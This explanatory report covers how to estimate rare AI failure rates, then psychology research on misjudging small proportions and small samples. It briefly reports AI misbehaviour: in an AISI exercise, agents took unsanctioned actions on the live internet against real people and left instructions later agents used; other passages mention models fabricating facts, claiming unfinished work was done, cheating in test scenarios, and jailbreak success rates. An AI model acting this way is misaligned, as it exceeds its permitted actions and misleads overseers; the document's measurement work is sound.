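# Estimating how often AI systems fail in rare ways, from small samples and judgement

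## What a rare failure rate is and why tests miss it

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its uses in which it does a defined harmful thing, such as giving instructions for a crime or claiming to have finished work it never did. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, try to estimate these rates before releasing a new model. They send the model test inputs (prompts), label its answers and publish many of the results in a system card, a document on the model's capabilities and risks. Ordinary sampling is enough to detect common failures, since a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers turns up about fifty times in a thousand tests.

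Rare failures are harder to measure, mostly because a model handles far more queries after release than in testing. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a released model may process billions of queries a day. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) can fail thousands of times in testing and still work once in a million attempts after release. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) argue in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the failures that determine whether a system is safe to release are often so rare that a test set of practical size is unlikely to contain even one.

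### Three choices inside one fraction

A failure rate is meaningful only once someone has specified which behaviour counts as a failure, what the denominator counts, and which inputs the model receives.

A failure rate depends on how the behaviour is defined. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, including "fabricated facts". They counted a fabricated fact only when the model presented something as true although its own written reasoning indicated that it was not, which excludes honest mistakes. Under that definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a rate of about 322 per 100,000 answers. A definition that included every factual error would almost certainly give a much higher rate.

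The denominator of a failure rate can be the number of responses, conversations, agent runs or users. If a system fails once per 100,000 responses and a conversation holds ten responses, one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, provided that failures never share a conversation. If failures come in fives, because a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong, only one conversation in 50,000 contains any. A user who receives 2,000 responses a year has about a 2% chance of getting at least one failure in that time if failures are spread randomly across users, which they may well not be.

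A failure rate also depends on the inputs. A representative sample is drawn at random from the traffic that the system will receive. Even data from real traffic can omit some of it. The ChatGPT figures of Williams and colleagues, for example, leave out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. The product around the model matters too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where standing safety instructions precede each conversation, than through the programming interface without such instructions, so one failure rate would not describe both.

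### Expected failures and the chance of seeing one

If a system has failure rate p, the expected number of failures in n uses is np. Each use passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent uses all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When np is small, this chance is close to np.

For a model that fails once in 100,000 responses (p = 0.00001), they work out as follows.

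| Responses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically certain |

Suppose a model fails once in every 100,000 responses. A team that tests it on 1,000 prompts will see no failures 99% of the time, yet the model will produce about 100 failures in its first 10 million responses. The test also can't distinguish this model from one ten times safer, which would pass 99.9% of the time. A test with no failures does rule out high rates, and statisticians express how high with an upper bound, but it provides very little information about rates far below 1 divided by the number of prompts tested.

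The middle row shows that a set of 100,000 tests has a 63.2% chance of catching a one-in-100,000 failure, so more than a third of such sets would miss it. Schwarzer and Niekum use the general form of this result, which is that the chance of catching a one-in-n failure in n tests, 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, is close to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, for any large n.

The formula for expected failures holds even when failures come in clumps. The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes independence, and real failures often aren't independent, because a particular kind of request triggers them. To study this problem, Schwarzer and Niekum mixed a small group of high-failure tasks into a large number of harmless ones. They chose the proportions so that a small test set usually contained no high-failure tasks, while a full deployment contained about three. When the expected number is three, the chance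 of at least one is 95%. In a test one hundredth the size, the expected number is 0.03 and the chance is 3%. A test that includes none of these tasks misses all the failures they would have produced.

A failure can also appear in a test sample without being recognised. For misbehaviour that nobody had yet named, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. They had about 700,000 items and allowed for up to ten unknown types, so the lowest rate they could claim to detect was about 2.9 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases. A new behaviour with a rate of one per 100,000 would appear seven times on average in a sample of that size, and would reach ten only about one time in six.

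### One incident, several rates

A real case shows how far the unit can move the number. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which AI agents, models that work through many steps with software tools, had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Staff catalogued 19 such actions and found no resulting real-world harm. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. From those counts one can calculate all of these:

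| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 / 122 | 8.2% |
| Unsanctioned actions per 100 runs | 19 / 122 | 15.6 |
| Affected runs, Mythos 5 | 9 / 43 | 20.9% |
| Affected runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 / 35 | 2.9% |
| Affected runs, the other five models | 0 / 44 | 0% |

Every line is correct. The 15.6 counts actions, and one run can contain several, so reading it as the percentage of runs that went wrong would nearly double the true figure. The pooled 8.2% depends on how many runs each model got, and it would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5. If AISI had divided by the agents' individual steps, the rate would have been under 0.1%, assuming 200 steps per run purely for illustration.

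The 19 actions were clumped too. AISI traced most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so 19 is a poor measure of how many separate times something went wrong. One agent also left behind instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the ten affected runs were not independent either.

None of these rates can be applied to ordinary use. The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty task description made the task appear impossible to complete within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Multiplying 8.2% by the number of agent sessions worldwide would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of how often it occurs.

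The unit of a failure rate should also include the number of attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula above would give 38% at ten attempts and over 99% at a hundred. The observed rates rise more slowly, probably because some targets are easy to attack successfully and others hardly ever fail.

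### Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic

Much of the testing before release uses inputs chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's system cards report results on one such set, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's failure rates on that set with its rates in ordinary ChatGPT traffic after release. The last column is the rate on Challenging Prompts divided by the rate in ordinary traffic.

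| Behaviour | Challenging Prompts | Ordinary traffic, per 100,000 answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

As expected, failure rates are far higher on the difficult prompts than in use. Converting one column into the other is hard because the ratio between them ranges from 60 to 1,200 and the order of the behaviours changes. Violence failures are more common than sexual content failures on the difficult set, but sexual content failures are eight times as common in use. Two behaviours with no recorded failures on the difficult set later occurred in use.

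A model's failure rate in use is an average across kinds of prompts, weighted by how often each kind occurs. A test made up only of difficult prompts can't supply those weights, so its score alone doesn't determine the rate in use. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is difficult, and the model fails on 10% of difficult prompts and one in a million of the rest. The overall rate is 0.001 × 0.10 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 10 per 100,000. If only one prompt in 10,000 is difficult, the overall rate drops to about 1 per 100,000, although the model still fails on 10% of the difficult prompts.

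A better score on difficult prompts is only weak evidence of fewer failures in use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the difficult set but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in traffic. Williams and colleagues had 13 comparisons in which a rate in traffic changed by at least half, and the rate on the difficult set moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult set, so the set showed no change in either direction.

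Adversarial tests are still worth running because they can find severe failures that a random sample would have to be impossibly large to reach. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method of replaying past traffic through a new model and puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing a case. A search aimed at the weak spot may find one in an afternoon, which would show that the failure can happen but wouldn't show how often it will.

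### Percentages without denominators

Developers publish a mixture of these things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on challenging prompts and another that forecasts misaligned behaviour from simulated internal coding traffic. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's rate of harmless answers to single requests is slightly lower than its predecessor's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. It also notes that the agent tests ran without the extra safeguards used in production. A comparison with a predecessor helps someone choose between the two models, but it doesn't provide a value of p for the formulas.

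Even an exact percentage may not show how many answers were tested. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* listed a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that violated its usage policy. The remaining 1.24% is a share of violating requests, which most users seldom send. The margin depends on the number of answers tested, which would be roughly 5,600 if the margin is a 95% interval and roughly 1,500 if it is one standard error.

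A reported failure rate of 0.0% is hard to interpret because it could come from 100 prompts or from 100,000, which are very different amounts of evidence. Any rate below 50 per 100,000 also rounds to 0.0% at one decimal place, and a rate just under that threshold means nearly 5,000 failures in 10 million responses. Of the nine kinds of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues compared, seven had rates in GPT-5.4's ordinary traffic that would round to 0.0%.

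Some publishers do state the unit. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company whose business is attacking AI models, labels its cheating score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% on that measure. Because the score is an average, 0.8% could mean that the agent cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and in none of the other 24, or that it cheated occasionally in all 25. The average also weights the scenarios equally, although users will not encounter them equally often.

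### The order of work

A prior is what the team believes about the rate before seeing the test result, expressed as a set of possible values with a weight on each. Teams often start from the previous model's rate. For example, the rate of violence in ordinary traffic went from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 13.7 with GPT-5.4, so the old rate would have been a decent guess for the new one. A grader is the person or model that labels each output as a failure or not. Graders make mistakes, so the number of outputs labelled as failures can differ from the number of actual failures. Calibration is how closely stated rates or probabilities match what then happens, and nobody can judge it until the system is in use.

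The team first defines the behaviour, the unit and the inputs, and writes down a guess at the rate before seeing any results. It then counts failures in a test, corrects the count for the grader's mistakes, and extends the estimate to rates and volumes that the test could not reach. After release, it checks the forecast against real use.

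## How people misjudge small proportions

A team that writes down a failure rate before testing is estimating a small proportion by judgement. Psychologists and polling companies have studied such estimates mostly by asking the public what share of a population belongs to some group. People tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, and for the smallest groups the average guess can be more than ten times the true share.

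### Survey evidence

In January 2022 the polling company YouGov asked two samples of 1,000 American adults to guess what percentage of the country's adults belonged to each of 43 groups. The average guess for transgender people was 21%, roughly 35 times the true share of about 0.6%. The average guess for Muslims, who make up about 1% of adults, was 27%. Respondents underestimated large groups, guessing on average that 65% of adults had at least a high school degree when 89% did. Their guesses were most accurate for groups close to half the population, such as married people (55% against a true 51%).

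People overestimate the size of small groups even when they have no reason to fear them. YouGov's respondents thought that 34% of adults were left-handed, about three times the true share. They also thought that 30% of Americans lived in New York City, when only 3% do, as Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* notes. Members of a minority were often worse than outsiders at guessing its size. On average, Black Americans estimated that 52% of adults were Black and other Americans estimated 39%, while the true figure is 12%. A popular explanation for such errors is that people exaggerate the groups they fear or hear a lot about. Fear may well add to the error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* describes research by Rebecca Ponce de Leon and colleagues in which people overestimated the presence of groups that they saw as a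 threat to their values.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, reanalysed two international surveys. In one, the polling company Ipsos asked 11,527 people in 14 countries about seven groups in their own country, including Muslims, the unemployed and people aged 65 and over. In the other, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the share of residents born abroad. Landy and colleagues averaged the guesses for each country and each question. In 95 of the 98 Ipsos averages and 19 of the 20 European ones, people overestimated a small share or underestimated a large one.

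Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They found the same errors for shares with no political meaning, such as the share of Americans who own a washing machine or have a valid passport.

People are likely to overestimate small proportions, but they don't always do so. Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, asked just over 600 adults for 25 estimates about Great Britain. The respondents seriously overestimated the number of Muslims and gay people, but they were reasonably accurate about vegetarians, who are also a small minority, and they underestimated how many people receive state benefits.

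Explaining what percentages mean doesn't reliably help people estimate them. In spring 2025 YouGov repeated part of its survey, asking 3,906 Americans to guess the size of five groups: transgender people, gun owners, college graduates, pet owners and car owners. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, first read that 3% of American adults is 7.8 million people, roughly the population of Washington State, and that 20% is about 52 million, roughly California and Illinois combined. These comparisons lowered the guesses for all five groups. The estimates improved for transgender people and gun owners but got worse for pet and car owners, and the average error over the five groups rose, although YouGov had expected the comparisons to make the guesses more accurate.

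The same experiment shows that an average can misrepresent the typical respondent. Among people who received no help, slightly fewer than half put transgender people at 5% of adults or more, so the median guess was below 5%. That is still at least several times too high, but it is far below the 21% average of 2022. Part of the gap arises because a guess about a group of 0.6% can be too low by at most 0.6 points but too high by as much as 99. If 80 people out of 100 answer 1% and the other 20 answer 50%, the average is 10.8%, even though most of the group was nearly right.

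### Rescaling towards a typical value

Landy and colleagues argue that even a well-informed person would make most of these errors when unsure of the answer. They call the process uncertainty-based rescaling. One of their examples is the share of Americans who are Cambodian American, which is about 0.07%. Someone who has met almost no Cambodian Americans could reasonably suspect that their own circle is unrepresentative, because most groups they know about are much larger, and so raise their guess towards the size of a typical group. If people's impressions are noisy, this adjustment reduces their total error over many groups, but it makes them overestimate the smallest groups and underestimate the largest.

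A typical group could be as large as 50% of the population, because every group has a counterpart made up of everyone else. A 3% group implies a 97% group, for example, and each such pair averages 50%. In daily life, people probably think about minorities more often than about their counterparts, which would make the typical size lower.

To turn this into a formula, Landy and colleagues assume that people judge proportions by their odds, meaning the share that belongs to the group divided by the share that doesn't. They also assume that people perceive odds on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the odds of a proportion p is its logit:

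logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 50% is 0, that of 20% is about −1.4 and that of 6% is about −2.8. On this scale, the drop from 20% to 6% is about as large as the drop from 50% to 20%. The logit of 1% is about −4.6 and that of 0.1% is about −6.9.

The estimate is then a weighted average of the true value and the prior:

logit(estimate) = g · logit(true) + (1 − g) · logit(prior)

The prior here is a single number, the share the person would expect for a typical group. The weight g, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person relies on what they know about the particular group. With g = 1 they report the true share, and with g = 0 they report the prior for every question.

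Suppose the true share is 1%, the prior is 50% and g = 0.5. The logit of the true share is −4.6 and the logit of the prior is 0, so the estimate has a logit of −2.3, which is a proportion of about 9%. The table shows the results for other values, also with g = 0.5.

| True share | Estimate with a 50% prior | Estimate with a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1% |
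| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.32% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.32% | 0.032% |

The prior strongly affects estimates of rare things. Someone with a 50% prior overestimates a true share of 0.1% by a factor of about thirty, and someone with a 1% prior by a factor of about three. When the true share and the prior are both small and g = 0.5, the estimate is roughly the square root of their product.

YouGov's 2022 averages allow a rough check of the formula. Two groups, transgender people and Christians, are enough to determine g (about 0.28) and the prior (about 53%). The last column below shows what the formula then gives for each group.

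| Group | True share | Average guess | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.6% | 21% | 21% (used to set g and the prior) |
| Muslim | 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Jewish | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| Gay or lesbian | 3% | 30% | 29% |
| Asian American | 6% | 29% | 34% |
| Black | 12% | 41% | 39% |
| Married | 51% | 55% | 52% |
| Christian | 70% | 58% | 58% (used to set g and the prior) |
| High school degree or more | 89% | 65% | 66% |

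All seven of the other guesses are within five percentage points of the formula, which contains no information about any group except its size.

Landy and colleagues did the same thing more carefully, fitting the formula to all the answers in each survey. In the Ipsos data, the average guesses typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points, but from the formula's values by only 6. In the European data, the gap fell from 9 points to 5. These figures come from the same answers used to fit the formula, so they don't show how well it would forecast answers to new questions. A typical gap of 6 points is also large for very small proportions, since it is sixty times a rate of 0.1%.

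Respondents in all 14 Ipsos countries overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight. Yet in most of those countries the average guess was lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size, so if anything, people gave immigrants a smaller share than they would have given another group just as large. A high guess on its own is therefore poor evidence that someone has an exaggerated impression of what they are estimating.

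Similar compression towards the middle also appears outside population surveys. *Cognitive uncertainty* describes it in choices between gambles, in experiments where people update their beliefs on new evidence, and in surveys about future stock returns and inflation. Landy and colleagues don't claim that their formula describes the compression best, since several other models produce nearly the same curve.

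### Working backwards from a guess

If people distort proportions in a regular way, it is tempting to undo the distortion. Rearranging the formula gives

logit(true) = [logit(estimate) − (1 − g) · logit(prior)] / g

If an engineer guesses that a model misbehaves in 3% of conversations, the true rate implied by that guess depends on the values chosen for g and the prior.

| g | Prior | True rate implied by a guess of 3% |
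|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.10% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 8.7% |

All four pairs of values are plausible, but the highest answer is about ninety times the lowest. The prior also affects the direction of the correction. The engineer's guess is too high with a 50% prior but too low with a 1% prior, because in the second case the engineer has pulled their estimate of a fairly common failure down towards a rate they consider normal.

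The only way to find g and the prior is to ask the same people about several proportions whose true values are known. Plotting the logits of their guesses against the logits of the true values should produce roughly a straight line. Its slope is g, and the prior is the proportion at which the guess equals the true value.

The result can depend heavily on how one summarises the guesses. The YouGov averages gave g of about 0.28. But if the median guess for transgender people was just under 5%, as the 2025 experiment suggests, and the prior was 50%, then g for the typical respondent was about 0.58 or higher. For a guess of 3%, the first set of values implies a true rate of about 0.00025% and the second about 0.25%, a thousandfold difference between two reasonable readings of similar surveys.

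Working backwards also magnifies disagreement. If one engineer guesses 2% and another guesses 4%, then with g = 0.5 and a 50% prior the corrected figures are 0.04% and 0.17%, so a twofold difference becomes a fourfold one. The difference grows as g shrinks, and when g is close to zero, guesses barely change with the true proportion, so it can't be recovered from them. For example, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, participants answered questions about the meaning of words and predicted how many others would agree with them. They predicted about two-thirds whether the real figure was close to 0% or close to 80%, so their predictions can't be used to work out the true level of agreement.

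### Whether rare things attract attention

Rescaling happens when a person turns an impression into a number. On a rival account, the impression itself is already wrong. Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups in perception and memory* that people notice and remember what is uncommon, so members of a minority get more attention than their numbers warrant. In 12 experiments with 942 participants, they found that people overestimated how many minority group members they saw and remembered seeing. In several of these experiments, participants looked at sets of Black and White faces, and the experimenters controlled the proportions, so the true share was known.

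The two accounts have different consequences for correcting a guess. Suppose the true share is 1%, but the rare cases are so memorable that a person has the impression of 2%. With g = 0.5 and a 50% prior, they will report about 12%. Reversing the formula recovers their impression of 2%, which is still twice the true share.

The most disputed experiment compared two minorities of the same size. Participants overestimated the minority's share more when 25% of the faces were Black than when 25% were White. Kardosh and colleagues took this as a sign that participants' knowledge of American society added to the effect.

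Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) offered a simpler explanation in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*. The original experimenters had shown the faces on a white background, where darker faces stand out more. Gayet and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199 people, using white and black backgrounds, and found that the difference between the two minorities depended on the background colour. They then tested another 195 people with light and dark grey discs instead of faces and found the same kind of difference. They dispute only the role of social knowledge, and accept that people overestimate whatever is scarce in a display, such as a few blue marbles among many red ones.

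Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin defended the social interpretation later that month in *Reply to Gayet et al* (2022). The argument then moved on to rescaling. In a February 2026 letter, *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar described two results that they think rescaling can't explain. One is the difference between Black and White minorities at 25%, which they say also appeared in a preregistered replication (one with a plan published in advance). They don't discuss the background colour in the letter, so this result is hard to weigh.

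The other result is more of a problem for rescaling. When Black faces made up 45% of the display, participants' average estimate was above 50%. A weighted average can't lie outside the two values it combines, so a true 45% and a prior of 50% or less can't produce an estimate above 50%. With g = 0.5, an estimate of 55%, for example, would require a prior of about 65%, which is a strange expectation for a minority. The contrast between dark faces and a pale background might also have raised these estimates, but Gayet and colleagues did not test that.

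YouGov's survey contains a similar case. Black Americans' guesses for the size of their own group averaged 52%, but the group makes up 12% of adults. Given a prior of 53%, g would have to be close to zero, meaning that they ignored almost everything they knew about the group's size. It seems more likely that many of them were generalising from neighbourhoods and families in which Black people are a majority. Their sample would then be distorted rather than their memory, but this would also affect the impression before any rescaling.

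As of early October 2026, Guay and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the letter. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Kardosh and Sklar accept that both processes probably contribute, and Landy and colleagues had already noted that their model could start from a biased impression. The evidence so far favours rescaling as the explanation for the broad pattern across dozens of unrelated groups, with attention and distorted samples explaining some of the rest.

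### From the public to AI developers

None of these researchers asked AI developers to estimate failure rates, and there are several reasons to be careful about applying their results to such estimates.

The respondents were mostly members of the public with no professional reason to know the answers. Expertise probably helps, but experts make errors too. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy professionals with surveys of the public and found that the professionals consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. This is an error about proportions, although the study did not examine very small proportions or rescaling.

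A more serious limitation is that the surveys didn't cover proportions as small as many of the failure rates that matter to a safety team. The smallest true share in the YouGov figures above is 0.6%, or 600 per 100,000, while many of those failures occur fewer than 20 times per 100,000. Extending the formula to such rates, with the values fitted to YouGov's averages, implies that people would estimate a one-in-100,000 failure rate at about 4%. An engineer who works with such rates is very unlikely to guess that high. The form of the question may also have raised the public's answers, because the two international surveys asked for a number out of every 100 people, and the smallest whole number above zero on that scale is 1%. A team that records its guesses per 100,000 responses can at least give smaller estimates.

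Developers also have a different prior, since they often start from the previous model's rates, most of which are low. Rescaling towards a low prior would produce smaller errors, some of them underestimates. Suppose a team thinks 40 failures per 100,000 answers is normal and has g = 0.5. The team would guess about 14 for GPT-5.4's extremism failures (4.6 per 100,000), which is three times too high, and about 113 for its fabricated facts (about 322), which is nearly three times too low. The underestimate is more dangerous for a safety team because it makes an unusually frequent failure look ordinary.

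Attention could also distort developers' impressions. An engineer who has spent a week on one alarming transcript may well overestimate how common that failure is. But the displays in the disputed experiments contained minorities of 25% and 45%, so they don't measure how strong the effect would be at one in 100,000. There is also evidence of the opposite error, since people who learn about a risk from their own limited experience often give rare events too little weight.

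Ranking proportions is probably easier than estimating them. YouGov found that the public's guesses generally put the groups in the right order, and rescaling with a single g and a single prior would not change that order. Even so, respondents guessed a slightly larger share for Jewish Americans than for Asian Americans, who are three times as numerous, so rankings of failures with similar rates are not very reliable.

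A developer that has measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in earlier traffic could ask engineers who haven't seen the figures to guess each rate per 100,000 answers, and then plot the guesses against the measurements. The slope would estimate g for those engineers and that type of question, and could be used instead of a value borrowed from surveys about left-handedness and religion. With only 20 points and noisy guesses, the slope would be uncertain, and a correction based on it would be safest for failures whose rates fall within the measured range.

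## How small samples and wording distort judgement

An engineer's guess at a failure rate depends partly on what the engineer has recently seen and read. Someone who has run a few dozen clean tests has a different impression of the same model from someone who has just read an incident report. Psychologists have studied both situations, mostly with students choosing between gambles and professionals judging evidence in their own field. The participants were not AI testers, so any conclusion about AI testing is an inference, except where it follows from probability alone.

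### The law of small numbers

A large random sample closely resembles the population it comes from. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) argued that people, including trained researchers, expect the same of small samples. They asked psychologists at two professional meetings about an experiment on 20 people that had given a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. The psychologists estimated the probability that another 10 people would also give a significant result. Their median answer was 85%, but a reasonable answer is about 48%. Only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%. Psychologists at the mathematical psychology meeting did no better than those at the general one.

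People who expect samples to agree tend to look for a cause when they don't. In another question, a student had found a striking effect in 40 animals, then a weaker, non-significant effect in the same direction in 20 more. The most common advice, which 30 of the psychologists gave, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups. Chance could easily have produced that difference. Tversky and Kahneman thought that this habit preserves the mistaken belief that samples should agree, because a researcher who explains every discrepancy never notices that chance can produce them.

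A safety team could easily mistake chance variation for a change in its model. Suppose a model fails on 2% of a large pool of prompts, and two engineers each test it on 100 prompts drawn at random. They will find the same number of failures only about one time in five. Each has a 13% chance of finding none and a 14% chance of finding four or more. If one engineer tested last month's version and the other tested this month's, zero failures followed by four would look as if the model had got worse, even though both versions failed at the same 2% rate.

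People also expect chance to correct itself. Tversky and Kahneman described a city where schoolchildren have an average IQ of 100 and a researcher who tests 50 of them at random. The first child scores 150. Many people expect the sample to average 100, but the right answer is 101, because the other 49 children should still average 100. Similarly, if a model with a known failure rate of 1% fails on one of the first ten prompts, the expected total for 100 prompts is 1.9, not 1.

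More recent experiments, in which participants had money at stake, support the original claim and reveal a second error. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports that people overestimated how often short runs of coin flips would split evenly between heads and tails, and that the same people underestimated how reliably a large sample comes close to an even split. A tester who made both errors would put too much trust in results from 20 prompts and too little in results from 20,000.

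### Choosing from a description and from experience

Research on the description-experience gap shows most clearly how small samples affect choices about rare outcomes. In a choice from description, people read what can happen and how likely it is. In a choice from experience, they learn this by trying the options. People generally choose as if a rare outcome were more likely than it really is in choices from description, and less likely in choices from experience.

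*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two kinds of choice in 100 students, using six pairs of gambles. Half the students read descriptions of the gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing one button for a draw that paid real money. Each student worked on three pairs, so 25 students in each group answered each pair. The table shows three of the six pairs.

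| Gamble | Certain alternative | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |

In the top row the rare outcome is a large loss, and twice as many students accepted the risk when they had learned about it by clicking. In the second row the rare outcome is winning nothing, which put off far fewer of the students who had learned by clicking. In the bottom row the rare outcome is a large win, and the students who had learned by clicking found it less attractive. All six differences went in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had predicted, and they averaged 36 percentage points.

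Later experiments found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 datasets in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices from experience, and compared these with about 31,000 choices from description. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the table above, but only about 7.5 points when both were risky. It also grew as the rare outcome became rarer, provided the other option was certain.

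A release decision looks more like a choice in which one option has a sure outcome, because delaying a model causes a fairly predictable loss while releasing it carries a small chance of a much larger one. If the comparison holds, a team that relies on its own tests, which found no failures, would be more willing to release than a team that had read the true failure rate. The comparison is loose, however, because most of these experiments use a simplified task with two options and numerical feedback, as Olschewski et al. (2023) point out in *The future of decisions from experience*. The experimenters also counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, while a safety team may worry about a one-in-100,000 failure.

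### Rare outcomes that never turn up

Part of the gap arises before anyone judges the sample, because a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. In Hertwig and colleagues' study, students drew a median of 15 times per problem across both buttons. When one button had a 10% chance of a 32-point win, 18 of the 25 students never saw the win. Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 draws, and at least one possible outcome never appeared in 36% of the problems that people explored freely.

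The outcomes the students happened to draw had a large effect on their choices. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32 points, all 12 students who drew the loss less than 10% of the time took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who drew it at least 10% of the time.

A team that runs 20 tests on a model with a 1% failure rate has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of seeing no failures.

| Failures in 20 tests | Failure rate the team observes | Probability |
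|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 16.5% |
| 2 or more | 10% or more | 1.7% |

If the true failure rate is 1%, a team that runs 20 tests can't observe it, because 20 tests can only give 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. If 100 teams each ran 20 tests, about 82 would see no failures, and the other 18 would see a rate at least five times too high. The average across all 100 teams would be close to 1%, but most teams would see a rate that was too low. Aydogan and Gao (2020) make the same point about gambles in *Experience and rationality under risk*. Someone who sees a 5% outcome once in five draws has seen it 20% of the time, so small samples can also lead people to overestimate a rare event.

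These probabilities apply to AI tests as much as to gambles, as long as the team draws its prompts at random and the failures are independent. It is less certain how the 82 teams would interpret their clean records, but if they believed in the law of small numbers, they would assume a failure rate close to zero. But a model that failed a tenth as often would pass all 20 tests 98% of the time, so a clean record does little to distinguish the two models.

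### Rare outcomes that turn up and count for too little

People may also give a rare outcome too little weight after they have met it. The evidence for this is more mixed.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that missing draws explain almost the whole gap. Prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between described gambles, holds that they overweight small probabilities. Fox and Hadar reanalysed Hertwig and colleagues' data, replacing the true probabilities with the proportions each student had drawn. Prospect theory then predicted most of the choices, at about the same rate as it did for choices from description. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched the proportions the students had drawn, with a median correlation of 0.97.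 This suggests that the students remembered their samples well and that the gap came from the samples themselves.

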